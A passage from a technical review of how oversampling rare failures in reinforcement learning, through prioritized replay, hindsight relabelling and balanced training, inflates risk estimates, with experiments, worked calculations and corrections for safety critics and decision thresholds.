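| 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.87 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.34 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.02 | 1.97 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5.4 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

The measured returns follow the prediction closely. They are near 2 when the estimate is below 2, near 1 when it is well above 2, and in between when the two actions look equally good. This is good evidence that the bias comes from the mechanism Fujimoto and colleagues describe. Ordinary tuning can also solve the problem, since a small α or full weights work as well as SAMPLE.

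In the second problem, a safe chain of states leads to a reward of 1 after eleven steps, while a risky chain leads to a reward of 80 after two steps with probability 0.01. Prioritized replay had an average return of 0.84 over training, compared with 0.94 for both uniform replay and SAMPLE. In the final tests, SAMPLE reached a reward in 90 percent of episodes and prioritized replay in 60 percent. These final figures are less informative than the averages, because uniform replay also reached a reward in 60 percent of episodes and the standard errors were 10 to 16 percentage points. Once again, setting β to 1 removed nearly all of the gap.

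### Rare losses: FrozenLake and MinAtar

The evidence is less clear for rare losses, such as failures. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an icy 8 × 8 grid, earning 100 at the goal and losing 300 if it falls into a hole. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.99 and otherwise slips sideways.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculated that prioritized replay without weights can lower the average target in a risky square by 50 points when the estimate is correct. The estimate itself would fall by less, because as it falls, the error for a hole shrinks and the error for a safe move grows, which makes the sampling less lopsided. For a 1 percent chance of losing 400 points relative to a safe move, the formula gives an average target about 51 points too low at first, but a final estimate only about 17 points too low.

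The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over ten seeds. AVG used at most two siblings at a time.

| Method | Over the whole of training | Last 25,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 44% | 86% |
| Prioritized replay | 15% | 62% |
| SAMPLE | 40% | 87% |
| MODEL | 43% | 88% |
| AVG | 36% | 83% |

All three corrections recovered most of what prioritized replay had lost, but none clearly beat uniform replay. When Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof varied α and β, SAMPLE's advantage over prioritized replay was hard to distinguish from chance. After allowing for the 48 comparisons across the three problems, it was statistically clear in only two of the 16 FrozenLake settings, both with β = 0. With α and β both at 1, SAMPLE did worse on average than prioritized replay, although this could also be chance. SAMPLE did badly whenever α was 1, so correcting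 the outcomes doesn't protect an agent from concentrating too much on a few situations.

The last test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof changed each positive reward during training, subtracting 30 points with probability 0.02 and otherwise adding about 0.6, which left the average reward unchanged. They tested the agents on the original games. The table shows the average return over training, with five seeds per method.

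| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

The rare losses almost completely stopped prioritized replay from learning Freeway, where it scored 49.8 without them. A possible reason is that, according to the formula, the estimated value of scoring one point falls from 1 to about −0.04 when α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so an agent that acts on its estimates would avoid scoring. The effect should fade as β rises, but by then the agent has collected much of its experience while avoiding points.

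SAMPLE prevented most of this damage, but the experiment doesn't show that it is better than uniform replay. The two were statistically indistinguishable in four games, and uniform replay was better in Freeway. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof didn't vary α and β in these games. Full weights closed most of the gap in the smaller problems, so they might do the same here.

### When no state occurs twice

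SAMPLE needs several outcomes of the same action in the same state. A robot with a camera or continuous joint angles may never record exactly the same state twice. If it doesn't, each group contains a single transition, and SAMPLE becomes ordinary prioritized replay. The bias remains because a neural network gives similar states similar values. If the robot fails in one of 1,000 nearly identical states, prioritized replay trains on that state more often, which raises the estimated probability of failure for the other 999.

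For MinAtar, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof trained a separate network to compress each screen into a short code, then grouped transitions with the same code and action. The code had 256 possible values in four games and 1,024 in Space Invaders. They trained the network on 1.5 million screens from random play and kept it fixed while the agent learned.

Coarse codes put states with different risks in the same group. This harms SAMPLE less than AVG. SAMPLE trains on each transition with its own state, so it doesn't favour failures within the group, but it can no longer focus on the riskier states there. With one group for the whole buffer, it would be the same as uniform replay. AVG would train a dangerous state on the average target of a mostly safe group. If the codes are too fine, similar states end up in different groups, and the bias returns because the group that happens to contain the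 failure gets extra training.

Developers of a failure value function therefore have reason to prefer SAMPLE with fairly coarse groups. They could also use full weights, which don't need groups.

### Priorities based on what the agent can still learn

A large error can mean that the agent has something to learn, or just that the outcome was unlucky. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, try to separate the two. They train an ensemble of ten predictors, each of which estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. They then replace the error with the priority

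½ × ln(1 + E/A)

where A is the spread of outcomes that the ensemble expects from chance. E stands for the uncertainty that more data could remove, and they estimate it as the disagreement between the predictors plus the squared gap between their average prediction and the target.

In a test with five actions with the same average reward but different amounts of noise, ordinary prioritized replay replayed the noisy ones too often. The new priority worked about as well as a priority based on each estimate's true error, which an agent cannot normally know. On 57 Atari games, with three seeds each, the new priority gave a higher median score than ordinary priorities, even when both used the same ensemble. The ensemble made each training iteration about 60 percent slower on a CPU and 12 percent slower on a GPU.

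These experiments show that the method chooses better situations, but it still favours rare outcomes within a situation because the squared gap in E depends on the outcome of each transition. Suppose, in the example with one failure in 1,000 outcomes, that the ensemble has already learned the correct distribution and its members agree. A is then 0.000999. The failure gets a priority of 3.45 and each safe ending 0.0005, a ratio of about 6,900 to 1, compared with 999 to 1 for ordinary priorities. The developer would still need full importance weights or SAMPLE, and Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof describe the two approaches as complementary.

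Disagreement between the predictors, without the squared gap, is a safer priority. It depends on the state and action but not on the outcome, so using it doesn't change how often failures appear among siblings. But it is less effective at finding large errors, because predictors can agree on a wrong value. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found that adding the squared gap helped when the actions had different average rewards.

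### Hindsight replay makes failures look too rare

Hindsight experience replay (HER) relabels failed attempts as successes, so it underestimates the probability of failure when outcomes are random. *USHER* describes this as survivorship bias, which can teach an agent to "run red lights".

Its example is a robot that can take a short route through a square where it has a 75 percent chance of getting stuck. Suppose it tries this route 100 times, reaching the destination in 25 runs and getting stuck in 75. HER often uses four relabelled samples for each original one. If each relabelled goal is the place where the run ended, the 25 successful runs supply another 100 examples of reaching the destination, while the stuck runs supply examples of reaching the square where they got stuck. Among all samples with the destination as the goal, 125 arrive and 75 get stuck, so the success rate appears to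 be 62.5 percent instead of 25. The odds of success are five times too high, as if the developer had included each successful run five times. In the paper's experiment, HER chose the short route and succeeded less often than ordinary Q-learning.

*USHER* calculates how much more often each next state appears because of the relabelling. This factor is the chance of later reaching the goal from the next state, divided by the chance of reaching it from the current state. Dividing by the factor should remove the bias, but for a stuck robot the factor is zero. The relabelled data contain no stuck runs with the destination as the goal, and reweighting can't restore missing runs. *USHER* therefore draws 1 percent of the replacement goals at random. A stuck run paired with the destination this way gets a weight of 100.

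Such large weights make learning noisy, so *USHER* limits them. It performed best with a maximum weight of about 1.3, and the paper reports that the remaining bias is negligible in most environments once the maximum exceeds 2. The stuck robot needs a weight of 100, so a limit of 1.3 or 2 could leave much of the bias in that example. Blier and Ollivier's unbiased method avoids relabelling by calculating each reached goal's contribution directly, but its updates are noisier than HER's.

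A developer who combines hindsight with prioritized replay cannot expect the two errors to cancel. In the example above, hindsight divides the odds of failure by five, while prioritized replay moves probabilities towards 0.5 by an amount that depends on α, β and the number of steps left.

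## How do inflated risk estimates change decisions?

An agent that overestimates the risk of failure takes precautions that do more harm than good and turns down worthwhile tasks. The harm depends on how the developer uses the estimates. If she only ranks situations by risk, she loses nothing under prior shift. If she weighs each risk against the drawbacks of acting on it, she may do worse than with no model. The calculations below are original unless cited.

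### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a precaution costs c and always prevents a failure that would cost L. Without it, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of failure. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > c/L

This ratio is the decision threshold, t. If a fall is 100 times as bad for a robot as slowing down, t is 0.01. If slowing down prevents only half of the falls, t doubles to 0.02.

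Elkan gives a more general rule, in which every combination of decision and outcome can have its own cost. In terms of odds, the precaution is worth taking when

p / (1 − p) > (extra cost of a needless precaution) / (extra cost of a missed failure)

For the robot, a needless precaution adds 1 unit of loss compared with doing nothing, and a missed failure adds 99 compared with a prevented one. The break-even odds of failure are therefore 1 to 99, which is a probability of 0.01, so the two rules give the same threshold.

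The threshold can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card purchases, refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 15 percent, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds 3.8 percent.

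### Oversampling lowers the threshold

An agent trained on oversampled failures compares t with the inflated probability p′. Because the odds of p′ are k times the odds of p, the agent takes the precaution when

k × p / (1 − p) > t / (1 − t)

Solving for p gives the threshold that the agent actually applies to the true risk:

p > t / (t + k(1 − t))

With t = 0.01 and k = 999, this risk is about 1 in 99,000. The robot then loses an average of about 0.001 per run to falls, but gives up 1 to prevent them.

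Moving k to the other side of the inequality shows that the agent behaves as if the extra cost of missing a failure were k times as large. For the robot, that cost rises from 99 to 98,901. A robot with correct probabilities would make the same decisions if its developer had set the cost of a fall at 98,902 instead of 100.

Developers can use this equivalence deliberately by applying Elkan's theorem on rebalancing. Some algorithms give only yes-or-no labels, with an implicit threshold of 0.5. To make such an algorithm apply a threshold of t, the developer multiplies the number of successes in the training data by t/(1 − t). For t = 0.01, this means keeping one success in 99.

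She must not also lower the alarm threshold to 0.01, because that would count the cost of a miss twice and make the robot slow down at a true risk of about 1 in 9,800. Elkan recommends training standard algorithms on the data as they are and using the costs only when making the decision. This also prevents the failure rate from accidentally determining the costs. For example, balancing the robot's data and raising the alarm at 0.5 would treat a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

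Inflation changes the decision only when the true risk lies between the lowered threshold and the original threshold t. For the robot with k = 999, that range is 0.00001 to 0.01, which includes the robot's average risk of 0.001.

A value function trained on repeated single steps into failure inflates the odds of failure by more when many steps remain, but this compounding has little effect on estimates near 0.01. With k = 50, a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a true risk of about 1 in 5,000, whether the robot in the earlier chain example has one step left or 100. Compounding matters more when the agent compares larger estimates with one another.

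### When only the ranking matters

Suppose an inspection team can check 20 robots a day and picks the 20 most likely to fail. Multiplying all the odds by k leaves the order unchanged, so the team checks the same robots. *Derivation of a novel risk assessment model of venous thromboembolism*, which oversampled patients with blood clots, likewise uses its estimates to rank patients. It does not present figures such as 85 percent for the highest-risk group as absolute risks.

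This works if the number of inspections is fixed in advance and all failures are equally costly. But a team that ranks robots by expected loss can check the wrong one first. Suppose one robot has a 0.1 chance of a failure costing 10, and another has a 0.001 chance of a failure costing 500. The expected losses are 1 and 0.5, so the team should check the first robot. With k = 999, the inflated probabilities are 0.991 and 0.5, which give expected losses of 9.9 and 250, so the team checks the second.

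### When the choice changes

The same problem arises when an agent weighs risks against benefits. Suppose it can choose between these options:

- Action A gives 10 and has a failure risk of 0.002.
- Action B gives 8 and has a failure risk of 0.001.
- Doing nothing gives 0 and carries no risk.

A failure costs 1,000, and the agent keeps the benefit even if it fails. The table shows the expected value that the agent calculates for each option.

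| Odds factor k | Action A | Action B | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 | B |
| 50 | −81 | −40 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent switches to B when k exceeds about 2, losing 1 per decision, and stops acting when k exceeds about 8, losing 8 per decision. It ranks the three options correctly by risk at every k, but as k rises, its risk estimates grow relative to the benefits.

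Inflation can also make an agent choose the more dangerous option. Suppose a robot on a slope has to get down, and failure would be a loss of 1,000. The careful route has a failure risk of 0.1 and takes extra time and effort equivalent to a loss of 50. The direct route has a risk of 0.5 and no extra loss. The expected losses are 150 and 500, so the robot should take the careful route. With k = 999, the estimated risks rise to 0.991 and 0.999, and the expected losses become 1,041 and 999. The robot then takes the direct route because failure seems almost certain either way.

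Overestimating risk makes an agent more cautious mainly when a safe option is available. When every option is dangerous, the inflated estimates are all close to 1, so the agent underestimates the benefit of reducing the risk.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers measure the quality of decisions with a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of cases, TP the number of correct alarms and FP the number of false alarms. The weight t/(1 − t) is the extra loss from a needless precaution divided by the extra loss from a missed failure. With a threshold of 0.2, one correct alarm offsets four false ones. *Calibration of risk prediction models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) explains that this threshold would suit a doctor willing to do at most five biopsies to find one cancer.

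Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a positive net benefit if t is below the event rate and a negative one if t is above it. Van Calster and Vickers call a model harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of either policy.

A model can rank cases well and still be harmful. The earlier classifier, with normally distributed scores, flags 90 percent of failures and 1 percent of successes at one alarm setting. In this example, a precaution costs 1, a failure costs 100, and 1,000 of a million runs would end in failure. The table shows the results when the robot takes a precaution whenever the estimated risk exceeds 0.01.

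| Policy | Failures prevented | Needless precautions | Total cost | Net benefit (in failures prevented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take precautions | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Use correct probabilities | 878 | 7,200 | 20,400 | 800 |
| Use inflated probabilities (k = 999) | 999 | 298,000 | 299,000 | −2,000 |
| Always take precautions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | −9,100 |

Inflated estimates prevent another 121 failures but make the policy about three times as expensive as never taking precautions. Dividing the odds by k would cut the total cost by more than 90 percent without retraining.

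### When overestimation is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1, 20 or 70 percent) and ranking ability (ROC-AUC from 0.57 to 0.998), then distorted the correct probabilities. Every distortion lowered net benefit, but overestimation made a model harmful only at some thresholds above the event rate. The loss was smaller for models that ranked patients well and for thresholds close to the event rate.

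The formula for the lowered threshold implies that inflation can make the model harmful only when t is above the event rate. Everyone the inflated model leaves untreated has a true risk below the lowered threshold, and therefore below t, so the model is at least as good as treating everyone. If t is below the event rate, treating everyone is better than treating no one, so the model is also better than treating no one and cannot be harmful. When t is above the event rate, treating no one is better than treating everyone, but inflation makes the model treat more people.

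Developers of systems that rarely fail are often in the second situation. For example, the robot's threshold of 0.01 is ten times its failure rate. Van Calster and Vickers multiplied the odds by at most 7.4, far less than the robot's factor of 999, so their simulations provide little evidence of how severe the harm can become.

They also give examples from real patients. A version of the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and strokes, overestimated risk in a large group of British patients. Over ten years, 6.6 percent of the women and 8.7 percent of the men had heart disease or a stroke, and the score was harmful at thresholds of around 20 percent and higher. A model for prostate cancer also overestimated risk and was harmful at some thresholds above the event rate of 40.7 percent. Other researchers tested both models on populations different from those the developers had used,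 so these examples show the effect of overestimation but not of oversampling.

In Van Calster and Vickers' case study of men treated for testicular cancer, a model built on 150 Norwegian patients was harmful at some thresholds when tested on 315 American patients, and recalibration removed the harm. However, they recalibrated and tested the model on the same American patients, which makes recalibration look more effective than it would on new patients. The model also underestimated low risks, which oversampling doesn't do.

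### What oversampling cost in practice

The most direct evidence comes from van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who calculated net benefit for their ovarian cancer models, which could help doctors decide whom to refer to a specialist surgeon. Every method of balancing the data greatly reduced net benefit. At thresholds of 0.3 and higher it became negative, so using the balanced models to choose patients would have been worse than referring no one. The odds factor was only about 4.2, but a doctor who intended to refer women with a risk above 30 percent would have referred those with a risk above about 9 percent.

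The result comes from one dataset and one type of model. The larger comparison by Andersen and colleagues did not measure net benefit, so it shows how much balancing distorted the probabilities but not how much worse the distortion would make decisions.

*Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* used SMOTE to predict which underweight babies would be in the lightest quarter. At a threshold of 0.5, SMOTE raised the share of these babies that the model correctly flagged from 22 to 63 percent, but it also raised the share of other babies wrongly flagged from 3 to 30 percent. If the test data had the same proportion of cases as the original training data, 24.8 percent, then for every 1,000 babies the original model would raise 54 correct and 25 false alarms, and the SMOTE model 156 correct and 224 false ones.

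A threshold of 0.5 implies that a false alarm does as much harm as a correct alarm does good. By that standard, the net benefit per 1,000 babies is 29 for the original model and −68 for the SMOTE model. If a false alarm did only a tenth as much harm, the figures would be 52 and 133, and the SMOTE model would be better. But a developer who thinks false alarms do so little harm should also use a lower threshold with the original model, which would narrow or remove the gap.

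In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a model trained on oversampled data predicted about 18 times as many coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease as occurred. Adjusting only the calibration intercept made the totals match, although the uncertainty was still a factor of two in each direction and the highest predicted risks were still too high. The reported net benefit, apparently that of the corrected model, was higher than for treating everyone or no one at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.28. Above 0.28, the model was no better than treating no one.

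Developers can miss these losses if they only compare models with each other. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration in some groups of patients lowered each model's net benefit but hardly affected the difference between models miscalibrated in similar ways. Two failure classifiers trained on the same balanced data could therefore look equally useful when both are harmful. Comparing them with always acting and never acting would reveal the harm.

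### Correcting only the threshold

If every decision uses the same threshold, the developer can leave the probabilities inflated and move the alarm instead. The correct alarm level for the inflated output is

kt / (kt + 1 − t)

The robot should slow down when the risk of failure is above t = 0.01, but oversampling has multiplied the model's odds of failure by k = 999. The equivalent threshold for the uncorrected output is about 0.91. Using it gives the same decisions as dividing the output's odds by 999, converting them back to a probability, and slowing down when that probability is above 0.01.

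*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* supports this shortcut with a proof that, if a model's score rises with the true risk, no recalibration can improve net benefit at a threshold where the score is already calibrated. Errors at other scores don't affect net benefit as long as they leave each case on the correct side of the threshold. So a developer who doesn't know k but has some labelled runs only has to find the output at which the observed failure rate is t.

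Adjusting the alarm level instead of correcting the probabilities is less useful when costs vary. In the credit card example, inflation with k = 50 would lower the true risk at which the bank refuses a $1,000 purchase from 3.8 to 0.08 percent, and a $100 purchase from 15 to 0.4 percent. The bank would need a different alarm level for every amount, so correcting the probabilities is simpler.

When the failure rate is uncertain, probabilities also need to be accurate over a range. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a lower and an upper limit for the event rate and averaging net benefit between them. For each event rate, they first correct the model's probabilities for the difference between that rate and the rate in the training data, then apply the threshold set by the costs. They spread the weight evenly over the log-odds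 of the event rate, so if the limits are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half of the weight falls on rates above 1 in 1,000.

Flores and colleagues applied a related measure, which weighted both kinds of error equally, to predictions of death in intensive care. ROC-AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients. But the predictions for African American patients were badly miscalibrated, while miscalibration caused almost no loss for white patients. The measure expresses ranking and calibration losses in the same units, so a developer can see which problem matters more. The miscalibration did not come from oversampling, and Flores and colleagues warn that the public data contain too few African American patients to generalise from.

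### Caution can prevent its own correction

An agent that learns from its own experience can keep overestimating a risk, because avoiding a situation prevents the agent from discovering that the situation is safe.

Suppose a robot estimates a 0.05 chance of falling on a ramp, weighted as if it came from 100 runs with 5 falls. The actual chance is 0.001. The penalty is 1 for avoiding the ramp and 100 for a fall, so the robot always avoids the ramp. It would need 400 runs without a fall to lower its estimate to 0.01, where both options have the same expected penalty. At the actual fall rate, the expected penalty for 400 runs is 40, compared with 400 for avoiding the ramp each time. But at the robot's current estimate it is 2,000, so the robot never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

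The robot corrects underestimates more easily than overestimates. If the actual chance of falling were 0.05 and the estimate 0.001, the robot would keep using the ramp, fall about once in every 20 runs, and soon raise its estimate. Overestimates should therefore be more common among the errors that remain after long training.

Oversampling makes this problem worse, but correcting for oversampling doesn't fully solve it. Suppose the actual chance of a fall is 0.005 and the robot bases its estimate on 100 ordinary runs. It has a 9 percent chance of falling at least twice in those runs, which would put the estimate at 0.02 or higher. The robot would then avoid a ramp that it should use, so the estimate would stay too high.

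Caution can also increase k. If avoiding risky situations reduces the robot's failure rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the developer still balances the training data, k rises from 999 to 9,999. The true risk at which the robot avoids a situation then falls from about 1 in 99,000 to about 1 in 990,000, so it avoids even more situations. Yang, Teh and colleagues' safety paradox also begins with a shortage of failures, but their feedback loop makes the agent less safe rather than too cautious.

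The *Freeway* experiment with prioritized replay may show this effect, although it did not isolate the cause. A neural network may correct an inflated risk estimate more easily than a lookup table, because experience on a gentle slope can also lower its estimate for a steep one.

The developer can reduce the problem by choosing precautions that still show whether the robot would have fallen, such as a safety harness that catches it. A detour doesn't show this, and slowing down shows only how often a slow robot falls.

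She can also let the robot ignore a small random share of alarms, preferably in a simulator or with a harness. If it ignores one alarm in 20, each run in which it does so should count 20 times when she estimates the failure rate without precautions. But she should divide the odds by k before trying this, because the error from oversampling is known in advance and she doesn't need to risk falls to find it.

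### Rules that ignore very small probabilities

The threshold c/L comes from maximising expected value, so it falls towards zero as the possible loss grows. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies an expensive precaution. Some philosophers reject this conclusion. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake.

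One of Monton's examples is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises expected value would pay any price to play, although the prize will probably be small. Another is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor for no good reason. He calls his rule Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus I Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*.

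Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* describes the rule as a two-step procedure: discard the outcomes whose probability is too low, then maximise expected value over the rest. Inflated probabilities interfere with the first step. If the cutoff is q, an inflated probability passes it whenever the true probability exceeds

q / (q + k(1 − q))

With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 and k = 999, the agent takes into account every risk above about 1 in 100 million.

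Suppose a failure would cost a billion and has a true probability of 1 in 10 million. The expected loss is 100, but the probability is below the rule's cutoff, so the agent should pay nothing to prevent the failure. The inflated probability is about 1 in 10,000, which is above the cutoff, so the agent would pay up to 99,900. Dividing the odds by k brings the probability back below the cutoff. The developer has to make this correction before applying the cutoff. If she applies the cutoff first, the inflated probability will be above it, and the agent will then use the corrected probability and pay up to 100 for a risk it should ignore.

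Inflation can also make the agent ignore a real chance of success. Suppose a rescue robot has a 1 percent chance of reaching someone and will otherwise fail. With k = 999, the estimated chance of success falls to about 1 in 99,000. If the robot treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, it would treat the rescue as impossible, although the true chance is 100 times that cutoff.

The developer also needs to define clearly which event the cutoff applies to. A robot with a 1 in a million chance of failing on each step has about a 10 percent chance of failing within 100,000 steps. If it applies a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 to each step separately, it ignores that risk. The developer should therefore apply the cutoff to the probability of failure over the whole task.

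Even then, if the developer misjudges π, a risk close to the cutoff can end up on the wrong side. If her estimate is twice the true value, the agent will keep some risks that are only about half the cutoff.

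## Can an inflated estimate serve as a safety margin?

An inflated risk estimate makes an agent more cautious when a safe option is available, but oversampling sets the size of this safety margin by accident. A developer with good reasons to want a margin can usually do better by dividing the odds by k and then choosing the margin herself. Some researchers overestimate risk on purpose by adding a penalty to the training loss. This adds caution in different places than oversampling does, and the evidence for it is mixed. The calculations below are original unless cited.

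### Why keep the inflation?

A missed failure usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The decision threshold already accounts for this, but only if the developer has estimated the harm correctly. She can easily underestimate it, for example by counting damage to a robot but not injury to a bystander. An inflated failure probability gives some protection against that mistake.

The failure rate in use, π, may also be uncertain. Suppose the developer thinks π is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average, which determines the expected loss, is about 0.005, but the middle value on a logarithmic scale is 0.001. If she corrects the model with 0.001, small probabilities will be about five times too low.

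Learned estimates also tend to be too low for the actions an agent chooses. A safety critic is a failure value function that vetoes or constrains an agent's actions. Suppose an agent compares 100 actions that all have a failure risk of 0.01, and the critic's estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate will be about 0.0018, so an agent that rejects actions with estimates above 0.005 will accept that action, even though its true risk is twice the limit. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary safety critic underestimated the boundaries of hazards in a simulated driving task.

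### Why correct it anyway?

These arguments justify a margin, but a much smaller one than oversampling often produces. In the examples above, the uncertain failure rate justifies a factor of about 5 and the choice among 100 actions justifies a factor of 5 or 6, for a combined factor of about 30. By comparison, balancing the training data for a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs multiplies the estimated odds of failure by 999.

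The size of this margin also depends on how rare failures are and how developers resample the data, rather than on how much caution the robot needs. Suppose one robot fails in 1 percent of runs and another in 0.1 percent. If developers balance the data for both, k is 99 for the first and 999 for the second, so the more dangerous robot gets the smaller margin. If the second robot's developer later switches to nine successes per failure to improve training, k falls to 111, and the robot becomes less cautious even though it is no safer.

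The margin can also vary between states. When a developer repeats single steps into failure in the training data, the inflation compounds over the remaining steps, so the margin is smallest just before a failure.

Multiplying the odds also gives little protection against dangers the model has missed. If the model assigns a real hazard a probability of one in a billion, a k of 999 raises it to about one in a million, still far below any ordinary threshold.

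Inflating the odds is equivalent to giving more weight to missed failures, so the developer can be just as cautious by correcting the odds and lowering the threshold. For a tenfold margin at a threshold of 0.01, she can divide the odds by 999 and lower the threshold to 0.001. The margin then stays the same when she changes the training data, and a colleague who wants to adjust it can see how large it is.

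### Intrinsic Fear trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a "fear model" trained alongside a Q-learning agent. The model predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a danger buffer. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its states from this buffer, labelled 1, and half from a buffer of safe states, labelled 0. The agent is penalised for entering states that the fear model rates as dangerous.

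The fear model's raw output overstates the danger whenever fewer than half of the states the agent encounters in use are dangerous. If the agent crashes once in 10,000 steps and the fear radius is 10, about 0.1 percent of states are dangerous and k is 999. The inflation grows as the agent becomes safer, because dangerous states become rarer in use but still make up half of each training batch.

Inflation also distorts the penalties relative to one another. If the penalty is proportional to the raw output and k is 999, a true risk of 0.1 gets a penalty only about twice as large as a true risk of 0.001. Multiplying both penalties by a constant leaves that ratio unchanged, but dividing the odds by k before computing the penalties corrects it.

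An inflated estimate may do little harm in the environments for which Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues designed the method. They assume that the best policy rarely enters states a few steps from catastrophe. A large penalty in those states then has little effect on the agent's performance. It does more harm if the agent regularly has to pass through states with a small risk, such as a narrow road where one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash.

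A related method lets the designer set how fearful an agent is. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a penalty modelled on fear in animals. They produced a range of avoidance behaviours by changing the threshold at which the penalty applies, and they compare these behaviours to anxiety disorders.

### A safety critic trained on recent runs

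Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, took the opposite approach and tried to keep their safety critic from becoming too pessimistic. Their agent first practises in a setting where failures are tolerable, then learns a harder task. The critic estimates a discounted probability of failure for each action, and the agent rejects actions above a threshold (0.1 by default).

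Srinivasan and colleagues' algorithm trains the critic on a small buffer of runs from the latest policy, without repeating failures. Data from older policies would make even careful actions look dangerous, because a careful step often leads to a fall if a clumsy agent takes the next one. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, training the critic on recent runs led to a significantly higher task reward, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

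During practice, the agent favours actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. This selects actions by predicted risk rather than outcome, so it doesn't make a given action's failures look more common than they are.

Two other choices do distort the estimates. The critic's targets assume that the next action comes from the unrestricted policy, but the agent rejects the riskiest actions, so the estimates are probably too high. Srinivasan and colleagues chose this because the critic overestimated risk so much early in training that the agent rejected most safe actions. The discount factor of 0.7, on the other hand, lowers the estimates. A failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a value of only 0.7⁷ = 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the agent can still accept an action that leads to it. The threshold therefore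 doesn't limit the chance of eventual failure to 10 percent.

In the experiments, the agent with a safety critic fell in about 1 percent of episodes in a navigation task and about 5 percent on the four-legged robot, where an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. In a third task, rotating a cube with a simulated hand, the agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but the agent without one performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the critic as sometimes overly cautious. These results show the benefit of a safety critic, but not whether inflating its estimates would help.

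They also show that a developer can adjust caution directly by changing a threshold. In the navigation task, a short route passes between two lava pits and a longer one goes around them. The agent took the long route with a threshold of 0.05 and the short one with a threshold of 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold, but the proof doesn't cover most rare failures. It assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, this excludes a robot that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on each step. The proof also assumes that the critic's estimates are correct.

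### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) uses risk estimates to decide which of two policies should act. The method first learns where the agent is likely to violate a constraint, using previously recorded data. A task policy then pursues only the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely. In a comparison with five earlier methods, it traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently on six simulated tasks, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

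Using recorded violations inflates the estimates only if someone selects the data by outcome. If this selection multiplied the odds by 50, a handover to the recovery policy meant to happen at a risk of 1 in 10 would happen at a true risk of about 1 in 450. The recovery policy would then often interrupt the task needlessly. It could still find the safer actions if the inflation did not change how the actions rank by risk.

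### Conservative safety critics overestimate on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. They describe no oversampling of failures. Instead, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

α × [average estimate for actions in the replay buffer − average estimate for the current policy's actions]

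Minimising this penalty raises the estimates for actions that the current policy chooses and lowers them for actions in the buffer. For a table of values with fixed targets, the two parts of the loss balance when

estimate = target + α × (share of the action under the current policy / its share in the buffer − 1)

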